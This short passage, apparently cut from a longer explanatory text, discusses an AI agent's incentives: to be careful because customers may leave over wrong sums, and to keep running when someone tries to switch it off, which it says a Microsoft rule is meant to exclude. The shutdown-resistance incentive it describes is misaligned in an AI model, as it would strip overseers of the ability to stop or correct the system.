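The agent has an extra reason to be careful, because its customers may leave if its sums are wrong. It also has a reason to keep running when someone tries to switch it off, which Microsoft's rule is meant to exclude.
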